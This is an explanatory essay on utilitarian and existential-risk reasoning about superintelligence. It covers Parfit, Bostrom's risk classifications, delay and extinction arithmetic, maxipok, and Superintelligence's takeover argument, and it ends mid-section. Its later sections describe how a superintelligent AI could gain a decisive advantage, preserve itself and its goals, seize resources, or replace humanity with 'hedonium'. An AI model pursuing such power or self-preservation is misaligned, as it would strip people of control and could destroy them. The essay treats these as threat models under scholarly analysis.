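# Utilitarian ethics and existential-risk reasoning in debates about superintelligence

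## Utilitarianism, expected value and existential risk

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and AI researchers have used both ideas in arguments about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in almost every cognitive task. They reason that if the future could hold a vast number of worthwhile lives, even slightly reducing the chance of losing it matters more than nearly anything else people could do.

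Much of this work developed around effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the dominant one. Groups tied to effective altruism have funded AI safety research for years. By September 2026, US officials were attacking the movement by name, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

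### The argument in four steps

Stripped down, the case for treating superintelligence as a priority goes like this:

1. Companies or governments may build superintelligence.
2. If they do, it may kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans.
3. Either outcome would be worse than almost any other harm.
4. So reducing the risk should take priority over most other goals.

The claims that someone may build superintelligence and that it may destroy or overpower humanity are empirical, while the claim about how bad that would be is moral. The conclusion is about policy, and it also depends on premises missing from the list, mainly that people can reduce the risk without sacrificing too much.

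The empirical part can be studied without ethics. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) works from two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity. It then lays out the ways the future could go if humanity survives. Someone could accept both premises while holding any moral view or none.

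The argument that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe combines several claims. *Loss of control*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, lists four: humans will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, such systems may be inclined to seek power, they could succeed in disempowering humanity, and people might create them without enough safeguards. The usual worry is a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. A badly specified goal could be enough to cause catastrophe, even without malice. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes alignment from control, which concerns whether humans could contain or switch off a system more capable than themselves.

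All of this assumes that intelligence alone would not make a system benevolent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a Kantian tradition in ethics suggests otherwise, because it holds that greater rationality brings a better grasp of morality and a better ability to act on it. The forecast therefore depends on moral philosophy at this one point.

"Existential" risk also covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) includes futures in which civilisation collapses permanently or stops advancing far below its potential, as well as a rich world of machines with no conscious beings left to enjoy the wealth. He defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*. This definition matters a good deal in debates about AI successors, because it means that a future without biological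 humans need not count as a catastrophe.

### Adding up wellbeing

The online textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* sets out a few commitments that utilitarians share. They judge acts by their outcomes, and outcomes by the wellbeing of the individuals in them. They are impartial, so a given amount of wellbeing counts the same no matter who has it or where or when that person lives. They also aggregate gains across people, so giving five people a benefit counts five times as much as giving it to one. The usual, maximising form of the theory counts only the best available act as right. Many utilitarians now prefer a graded version, on which saving 999 people is very nearly as good as saving 1,000, and it would be odd to class it with saving nobody.

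Utilitarians count the far future because they are impartial about when people live, but they disagree about whose wellbeing to include. Total utilitarianism adds up wellbeing over all lives, so creating an extra happy life counts as a gain. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create people is no loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson distinguished making people happy, which he considered good, from making happy people, which he considered morally neutral.

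In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. He found this very hard to accept. Person-affecting theorists have a different problem. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to conceive a child whose life will be nothing but suffering. If that child's misery is a reason against creating it, they have to explain why a happy child's happiness is no reason in favour.

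Expected value is the tool for handling uncertainty: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then sum. Take a choice between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 50% chance of saving 150. The long shot saves 100 lives in expectation (0.10 × 1,000) and the safer option 75 (0.50 × 150), so someone who maximises expected value picks the long shot, even though nine times out of ten it saves nobody. Applied to extinction, this gives

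$$\text{value of reducing the risk} = \Delta p \times V$$

where $\Delta p$ is the cut in the probability of extinction and $V$ is the value of everything that extinction would destroy. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, lowering the risk from 10% to 9% is worth 80 million lives. A total utilitarian adds every future life to $V$, which Bostrom puts at $10^{16}$ lives on his most conservative assumptions.

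### Parfit's three outcomes

Long before superintelligence was widely debated, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction would prevent nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

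Some rough arithmetic, with made-up numbers, shows why a total utilitarian would see a bigger difference between a 99% war and extinction than between peace and a 99% war. Suppose that after a war kills 99% of today's 8 billion people, the survivors' descendants get back to 8 billion within a thousand years, and humanity then lasts another ten thousand, with lives of 80 years each. Compared with peace, the war causes 7.92 billion deaths and prevents at most 100 billion lives during the recovery. Killing the last 80 million people as well would prevent a further trillion lives, about nine times the loss from the war. If humanity would instead have lasted Parfit's billion years, the ratio is around a million.

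The result depends heavily on the survivors recovering. If they never rebuilt, the 99% war would have destroyed most of the future, and the sizes of the two gaps would change considerably. The result also assumes that future lives would be good.

A person-affecting theorist comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone counts 7.92 billion deaths in the first war and 80 million more in the second. The theorist does not count the trillion unlived lives, because their absence is not a loss for anybody. The difference between peace and the 99% war is therefore 99 times the difference between the two wars, which is close to the ordinary judgement that Parfit was trying to overturn. Parfit thought that creating a person with a good life *benefits* that person, and he saw that this view allows the unlived lives to be counted as missing benefits in person-affecting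 terms. Narveson denied that existence can be a benefit in this sense.

Wars are a slightly unclear test because they mix killing with not creating. A case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover separates the two. Everyone alive takes a pill that gives them the best possible life but makes them infertile, so humanity ends without anyone dying sooner. Jeff McMahan, who regards extinction as the worst outcome practically possible, thinks that taking the pill makes things worse, because the people who would have lived matter for their own sakes. In a recent reply, *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) grants that merely possible people matter, and even that they sustain a loss by never existing, but denies that this loss counts. On Roberts's view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who sustains it exists in that outcome at some time. Creating a miserable child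 therefore makes the world worse, because the child exists and suffers, but failing to create a happy child does not, because that child never exists in the resulting world. Roberts's everyday version is that people don't have to have children, but if they do, they should make things better for them rather than worse.

The two camps probably disagree mainly about whether that line is principled or just convenient, and the answer affects policy. Roberts worries that if extinction is the very worst outcome, avoiding it could justify a future that is much worse for many of the people who live in it. McMahan needs a limit on what avoiding extinction can justify. Roberts's neutrality holds only when other things are equal, so it doesn't extend to an AI catastrophe that killed 8 billion people, which would be nothing like Glover's pill.

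### Fearing extinction without being a utilitarian

Parfit noticed that his ranking, including the claim that the last 1% matters most, would appeal both to classical utilitarians and to people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness. The second group cares most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Extinction would prevent the highest achievements in all of these, which Parfit expected to come in future centuries.

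There are also reasons to prevent human extinction that don't depend on utilitarianism. A person who cares only about staying alive has reason to object to a 10% chance of dying, and a parent has the same reason on a child's behalf. Bostrom, after making the utilitarian case, gives several other arguments. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes our interest in the lives of our children and grandchildren, and to which we owe some loyalty. Bostrom adds a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us, the likelihood that most people would favour protecting humanity if they thought it over, and the religious idea that God might be displeased if we destroyed His creation. The public seems largely persuaded already. Stefan Schubert and colleagues at Oxford surveyed 183 Americans about human extinction. Almost 80% thought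 it would be bad, and participants strongly agreed that there is a moral obligation to prevent it, according to the British Psychological Society.

Rights give a more demanding kind of reason, since they concern what one party may do to another. Whoever builds a dangerous system exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a related legal argument. They argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because of the right to life in international human rights law, together with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Their argument requires only a risk above zero and an enormous possible harm, not an agreed probability. That threshold seems too low by itself, since many technologies carry some conceivable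 risk of disaster. The argument is plausible for AI because there is evidence that many people in the field take the danger seriously.

These different starting points matter more when the probability of extinction is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and asks what governments should do if it is "only" that. For people alive today, 10% means 800 million expected deaths. A utilitarian, a parent and a human rights lawyer can all agree that this is intolerable without settling anything about future generations. If the risk were one in a million, the expected toll among the living would be 8,000, which is serious but on the scale of an ordinary public-safety problem. A total utilitarian using Bostrom's $10^{16}$ lives would still value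 removing that risk at ten billion lives, more than the whole present population. At such low probabilities, the utilitarian calculation can justify a priority that the other reasons can't, but it is also most open to attack.

### Why utilitarians disagree about what to do

Utilitarians need not accept the four-step argument, which works only if, among other things, the future is worth having. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, assesses several utilitarian theories separately because they value the future differently. Negative utilitarians give reducing suffering priority over adding happiness. Average utilitarians value extra people only if their lives raise average wellbeing, and critical-level utilitarians count a new life as a gain only if its wellbeing passes some threshold. Even on the total view, the future could be bad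 overall. Some philosophers expect humans to go on inflicting so much suffering on animals that extinction might be the better outcome, and there are similar fears about digital minds, possible conscious beings that run on computers. Parfit himself later wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which Mogensen notes is a much weaker claim than that they "will".

Two people with identical ethics, both leaving future generations out, could still disagree about existential-risk work because they accept different empirical estimates. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, an older essay with figures from around 2017, 80,000 Hours guessed that $100 billion of spending could lower existential risk over the next century by one percentage point. Counting only a present generation of about 10 billion people, that would save 100 million lives at $1,000 each. The essay also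 cites a more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis, who assumed a lower risk and arrived at roughly $300,000 per life. A leading malaria charity was then saving lives for about $7,500 each. Existential-risk work would therefore save about seven times as many lives per dollar as malaria nets on the first estimate, but only a fortieth as many on the second. Adding future generations would favour existential-risk work on either estimate, but only for people who think they should be counted.

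Utilitarians who agree that the risk is large can also disagree about how to respond. One argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formalises, holds that AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human weaknesses. It concludes that because society already has good reasons to address those weaknesses, there is little need to spend heavily on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover. The paper calls the final inference debatable, and it does seem weak, because a measure worth taking anyway may still fall far short of what a takeover scenario would require. Others worry about the drawbacks of restricting AI. Even according to the 2025 proposal for an international agreement, halting superintelligence would forgo useful AI capabilities and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. A utilitarian who judged those drawbacks, or the technology's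 benefits, to be large enough could favour building it sooner.

Finally, according to *Types of Utilitarianism*, utilitarians almost universally recommend making everyday decisions by tried rules, such as honesty and respect for the law, because calculating consequences case by case is error-prone. It would be strange to drop that caution for guesses about superintelligence, which are harder to check than almost any everyday forecast. A utilitarian who accepted every step of the argument would still have reason to distrust a calculation that favored deceiving the public to make the future slightly safer.

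## 1965 to 2013: calculating the cost of extinction and delay

Writers connected intelligent machines with human survival well before anyone tried to count future lives. Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, that in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip humans and eventually take control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" (Good, 1965).

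Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes this condition, and much of the later debate is about whether it can hold.

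### Bostrom's 2002 classification

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by severity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. The world wars and the Spanish flu don't qualify, because humanity recovered from them. Bostrom divides existential risks into four groups, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot. He uses "posthuman" to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings that humans might become.

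| Group | What happens | An example from the 2002 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Crunches | Humans survive but never reach a posthuman stage | A stable world government stops technological progress |
| Shrieks | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a sliver of what was desirable | A small group picks the goals of the first superintelligence |
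| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition among digital minds weeds out everything unproductive |

Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence only fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He worried about a mistake in the system's goals. In his example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He also listed flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, because a system could take over and carry out faulty goals without exterminating anyone.

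He thought, subjectively, that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and added that even 1% would deserve very serious attention. The paper supports the 25% figure with a survey of scenarios and some indirect arguments, not a calculation, so the figure is best read as one informed person's judgement.

Bostrom's policy advice followed mostly from the fact that nobody can learn from an existential disaster by trial and error, so prevention has to come first. He imagined a country that was developing dangerous nanotechnology and refused all regulation. He argued that if inaction would probably destroy humanity, other countries could be justified in using force against that country. His example assumes a high probability of catastrophe, so it doesn't rely on multiplying a tiny risk by the value of a vast future.

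His view of superintelligence was close to Good's. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other threats, for instance by shortening the period between the first dangerous nanotechnology and a working defence, but that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He was arguing about the best order in which to develop technologies, and he assumed that superintelligence was more or less inevitable.

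### How many lives does a delay cost?

The large numbers came a year later. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the observation that stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and estimated how many simulated human minds its stars could power at once:

$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{stars} \times 10^{42}\ \text{operations per second per star}}{10^{17}\ \text{operations per second per brain}} = 10^{38}\ \text{minds}$$

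If each simulated life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means about $10^{38}$ fewer lives. A century has a little over three billion seconds, so the loss is about $3 \times 10^{28}$ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to $10^{29}$.

Bostrom's figure for a star's computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript about surrounding stars with computers, and assumes advanced nanotechnology that nobody has built. His figure for the brain's computing power is at the high end of the range he considered, which lowers the estimated number of minds. The estimate also assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences like ours. For readers who doubt that, Bostrom repeated the calculation with biological humans, supposing that an average star could sustain $10^{10}$ of them. The supercluster would then hold $10^{23}$ people at a time, and each second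 of delay would lose over $10^{13}$ potential lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

At this point in the paper, utilitarians seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology. Bringing settlement forward by a single second would add at least ten trillion lives, and hardly any charity could do as much good. Bostrom notes that the same reasoning works for people who don't equate wellbeing with pleasure but value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as they think that more of these things is better and that it doesn't matter when they occur.

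### Why safety beats speed for a total utilitarian

Bostrom then reversed the conclusion. A civilisation loses only some early years by starting late, but it loses its whole future if it dies out. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people's actions now are unlikely to change the starting date by more than years or decades. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

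He doesn't print the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled universe would produce a steady amount of wellbeing for $T$ years. A delay of $d$ years forfeits the fraction $d/T$ of the total. If humanity is otherwise likely to survive, reducing the risk by $\Delta p$ gains roughly the fraction $\Delta p$. The two balance when

$$d = \Delta p \times T = 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000\ \text{years}$$

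with $T$ set at one billion years. If galaxies stay usable for longer, the acceptable delay grows in proportion. It also grows if survival is less likely to begin with, because a delay costs nothing in the futures where humanity dies out anyway. With only an even chance of survival, the acceptable delay roughly doubles.

The figure of $10^{38}$ minds doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. The answer is 10 million years whether or not the reader thinks computers can be conscious. The size of the future makes both losses enormous, but the choice between them depends on how long the future lasts compared with the delay.

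The formula also implies that a ten-year delay is worth it if it lowers existential risk by more than one part in a hundred million. Anybody who accepts the premises and believes that pausing AI development would lower *total* risk therefore has a powerful argument for a pause. But the formula can't show that a pause would lower total risk. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that early superintelligence would reduce other dangers, and if he was right, a pause could raise the total. A utilitarian who makes risk reduction "priority number one, two, three and four", as Bostrom recommended, still has to find out which policy reduces risk.

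### A different answer for people alive today

The final section of *Astronomical Waste*, which gets far less attention than the paper's calculations, considers the person-affecting view that extinction is bad only because it makes actual lives worse. Suppose first that nobody alive today will live to see space settlement. Sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of roughly six billion lives, a loss Bostrom considers broadly comparable to continuing tragedies such as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be very important but would not outweigh every other cause, so a person choosing where to help would have to compare detailed estimates.

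A calculation that leaves out future generations can still produce huge numbers if some people now alive might benefit from the new technology. Anti-ageing medicine could keep them alive until then, or superintelligence could arrive within their lifetimes. Given how badly people forecast technology, Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%. He was less sure how much the benefit would be worth. Extra money does little for people whose basic needs are met, and Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But technology that expanded people's minds and let them live for perhaps billions of subjective years might not run into the same limits. If it didn't, even a 1% chance of it would have an enormous expected value for each living person.

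A person-affecting utilitarian who accepts all this wants both humanity and the people alive now to survive, and these aims can conflict. In the 2002 paper Bostrom gave the global death rate as 150,000 people per day, or about 55 million a year. In a population of six billion, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 60 million expected deaths. If everyone who dies before the technology arrives misses the same vast benefit, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 13 months, compared with 10 million years for the total utilitarian.

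This comparison is rough because it assumes that the benefit is so large that the ordinary years of life lost in a catastrophe hardly matter, and that survivors would receive it. But the gap is so wide that the choice of moral view can easily decide whether a slower, safer path is worth taking. Bostrom noticed the problem in 2002, when he wrote that if a desirable future has to include people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years away would count as a major existential risk. He left the question open then and returned to it in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

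### Yudkowsky on why AI belongs on the list

None of these sums shows that AI is especially dangerous. A total utilitarian could accept every number in *Astronomical Waste* and still choose to fund asteroid detection. The case for focusing on AI came largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. According to Burden, the institute first set out to build a safe advanced AI and only later moved towards dealing with the dangers. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The idea had little standing in those years. The astronomer Martin Rees, who also wrote a book on threats to humanity, compared belief in a coming technological singularity to belief in the Rapture.

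Yudkowsky's best-known early statement is a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). The book covers extinction and much smaller disasters, with a threshold for global catastrophe of about 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage (Baum 2009). Yudkowsky admits that AI is probably the hardest of the book's subjects to discuss. Scientists can estimate the annual chance of an asteroid strike from records and rule out some imagined accidents using well-tested physics, but neither method works for AI. He thinks this makes AI more worrying, because nobody can show that the risk is low.

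Ignorance alone doesn't make a disaster likely. The chapter also argues that people are bad at imagining minds unlike their own. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group read the stories with a superintelligent computer called "Uncomp" in God's place and made the same kind of mistake, though to a lesser extent. Yudkowsky infers that people who sincerely believe an AI would be alien will still picture something human. The experiment supports that inference, but it doesn't show how an actual AI would behave.

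The danger he describes starts with well-meaning researchers who keep adding algorithms that work without understanding the combined system. They expect it to be friendly because they want it to be. In his view, disaster comes from mistakenly believing they have succeeded. Not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly as long as the builders know that they don't know.

He also argues that people could discover the error too late. A nuclear reactor becomes self-sustaining when each fission causes, on average, at least one more, and physicists approach that point by adding material slowly. Yudkowsky suggests that AI could cross a similar threshold. If each self-improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, progress eventually stops, but at 1.0006 it accelerates. The analogy shows how gradual research might produce a sudden jump, but whether self-improving software would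 behave this way is an empirical question.

### A millionth of one percentage point

Bostrom restated the moral argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2013. This time he began on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it could support $10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of about a century each. One millionth of one percentage point is $10^{-8}$, so reducing the chance of extinction by that amount is worth

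$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}\ \text{lives}$$

This is 100 million lives, or, in Bostrom's phrasing, a hundred times the value of a million.

Bostrom then allowed for space settlement and digital minds, which raised the estimate to $10^{52}$ lives of ordinary length. He says that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-20}$, has an expected value a hundred billion times that of a billion lives, which is $10^{20}$ lives. His own inputs give $10^{-20} \times 10^{50} = 10^{30}$, so the printed result is ten billion times too small. If anything, the error weakens his case. But his conclusion holds despite an error of that size, which should make readers a little uneasy, because they can't use the plausibility of the answer to check the inputs.

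He concluded from these sums that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He also concluded that if somebody did save a billion lives, the side effects on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. The second claim is awkward for anyone trying to act on the theory, because those side effects would be extremely hard to predict.

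Bostrom anticipated the objection that nobody can measure such small probabilities, and answered that the possible error in an estimate is part of the risk. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but the analysis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. This is a good reason to distrust confident assurances of safety. The same reasoning should also lower very high estimates, since an analysis that makes disaster look nearly certain may be flawed too.

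### The assumptions behind the result

The first assumption is that value adds up without limit. If the value of extra people levelled off, so that the whole future could never be worth more than ten times today's population, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 800 lives instead of 100 million. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the conclusion requires only some significant part of what matters to keep adding up. This is a weaker requirement, but anyone who thinks value has a ceiling would still reject it.

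Discounting weakens the argument even more. If wellbeing is discounted by 1% for each year before it occurs, then $10^{38}$ lives ten thousand years from now are worth less than a hundred-thousandth of one life today. The 10-million-year trade-off shrinks to about one year. Bostrom thought the argument would survive some discounting, but it fails under a constant annual rate of this kind. This isn't much of an objection for utilitarians, who are impartial about when people live.

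The argument also assumes that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, because most people think that lives today usually are, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could surely provide decent conditions. However, a civilisation that could provide them might not do so.

Lastly, the effect of reducing the risk has to persist. Bostrom values a small improvement in humanity's chances as a share of the entire future, which is reasonable if a civilisation that survives the present dangers is then fairly safe. If it would face similar dangers every century, preventing a catastrophe now would extend its future by centuries rather than a billion years. Later critics of the arithmetic have stressed this point.

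### Maxipok

Bostrom first proposed maxipok in 2002 and repeated it in 2013: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule follows from expected value under certain conditions. Let $P$ be the probability of an OK outcome, $G$ the average value of the OK outcomes and $B$ the average value of the catastrophes:

$$\text{expected value} = P \times G + (1 - P) \times B$$

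If $G$ is vastly greater than $B$, and people can do little to change either, the only way to improve the total is to raise $P$. The second condition is more doubtful. When $P$ is 80%, making every OK future 1% better does as much good as raising $P$ by 0.8 percentage points, but that improvement doesn't count under maxipok. Critics have since attacked the rule on these grounds.

Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and wrote that there are moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. This is milder than *Astronomical Waste*, which argued that standard utilitarians should devote all their efforts to reducing existential risk. He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Physics doesn't completely rule out a cosmic accident that destroys the Earth tomorrow, so the worst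 case for every option is imminent extinction, and maximin implies that people should enjoy the time that remains.

The 2013 paper replaced the bangs and whimpers with four new classes of existential catastrophe: extinction, permanent stagnation, a flawed form of technological maturity, and later ruin. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never gets close to the most advanced technology possible, which Bostrom expected to include the ability to create superintelligent minds. A permanent ban on superintelligence could therefore be an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity from reaching that level of technology. A total utilitarian would consider the loss from a century-long ban almost negligible by comparison. A government applying maxipok to a proposed pause would have to estimate how much the pause would lower the risk from AI, whether it would prolong exposure to other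 dangers, and how likely it is to become permanent.

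## 2014 to 2019: Bostrom's Superintelligence and its first readers

In his papers up to 2013, Bostrom explained why an existential catastrophe would be so bad, but he wrote fairly little about why AI in particular would cause one. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) tried to fill that gap. Most of the book is about what a machine far more intelligent than people could do and would be inclined to do, and it discusses ethics in only a few places. Bostrom thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century, but he didn't claim that a breakthrough was close, and he warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

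### How an AI could end up in control

The argument for danger begins with speed. Bostrom writes the growth of a system's intelligence, $I$, as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. If the system becomes good enough at AI research, it eventually contributes more than everyone else combined, and from then on each improvement speeds up the next.

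Suppose outside researchers put in a constant effort $c$, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. For that to happen, the system must get easier to improve as it gets smarter, with recalcitrance falling as $1/I$. Once the system adds effort of its own, equal to $I$, growth follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I) \times I$$

In Bostrom's illustrative calculation, an AI's capability doubles in the 7.5 months after its contribution to its own improvement matches everyone else's, and grows a thousandfold within 18 months. Growth is this fast mainly because he assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, keeps falling. If it stayed constant, the same feedback would produce ordinary exponential growth, and if it rose fast enough, there would be no explosion. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or medium one.

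Speed affects whether one project can get far ahead of the others. Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. In six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, he found gaps of between one month and five years between the leader and the next country. Even a short lead could be enough. If AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence, a project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the self-improvement stage.

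A machine with that much power would be no threat if it had the same goals as people. But according to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an AI could use to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought a programmer in a hurry might well choose a goal like this, because code that counts the digits of pi is much easier to write than code that measures human flourishing.

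Bostrom also argues for the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same sub-goals useful. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use matter from other star systems, for instance to build computers for planning and fortifications for defence. He allows that an agent facing equally powerful rivals, or one without easy ways of using extra resources, might have little reason to expand.

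Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might be able to take control, might have goals that take no account of people, and would probably have a use for the resources people depend on. From these premises, none of which is utilitarian, he concluded that existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome.

### Where utilitarian reasoning comes in

Bostrom updated his count of future lives. He estimated that probes leaving Earth at 99% of the speed of light could reach about $2 \times 10^{20}$ stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. Computers powered by those stars could perform at least $10^{85}$ operations, and simulating a human brain for a century would take about $10^{27}$. That gives $10^{58}$ lives, a million times the figure he had used in 2013. In the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, the calculation only illustrates how much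 a superintelligence might control. It also measures the loss from extinction if failing to create those lives is a loss, which person-affecting theorists deny.

Bostrom also considered which goal to give a superintelligence, supposing that engineers could give it any goal they liked. He argued against installing any moral theory directly, including a utilitarian instruction to maximise wellbeing. He pointed out that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even someone certain that pleasure is the only good would have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy brain count twice, and what to do about very small chances of very great pleasures, and a wrong answer could be permanent.

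Bostrom considered two indirect approaches instead. In the first, Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought things through, and would act only where those wishes broadly agreed. In the second, the AI would be told to do whatever is morally right and left to work out what that is.

The second approach could go badly for humans even if it worked. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the only permissible act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom suggested keeping a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years, while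 the AI converted about a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium. He said he was inclined to prefer this option, and that doing so was consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

The mathematician Olle Häggström doubted that the loss was small. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) observed that the other galaxies are the same either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. Bostrom might be choosing $10^{24}$ thriving beings there over $10^{45}$ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that would be far worse than anything anyone has ever done. Calling the loss small as a fraction of the total might be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are fine. Häggström admitted that he shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve and objected only to how Bostrom described it.

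He seems to be right, and Bostrom's own arithmetic strengthens the objection. Bostrom calculated in a 2013 paper that cutting the risk of extinction by $10^{-20}$ was worth more than a billion lives. One galaxy in a hundred billion is $10^{-11}$ of the total, a loss a billion times larger, so someone who accepts the first figure can't dismiss the second as negligible. The simplest explanation is that Bostrom wasn't a strict utilitarian. He came close to saying so when he wrote that anyone who prefers the preserve doesn't put acting permissibly above everything else. The thought experiment shows that a theory that makes extinction look uniquely terrible can also recommend it, if something happier would replace humanity. Later writers on digital minds have taken that possibility more seriously.

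### The same risks, two views on speed

Utilitarian reasoning matters most for policy in *Superintelligence*'s chapter on strategy. Bostrom compares a person-affecting perspective with an impersonal one that is much like total utilitarianism. He works mainly from the impersonal perspective, then considers what changes under the person-affecting one.

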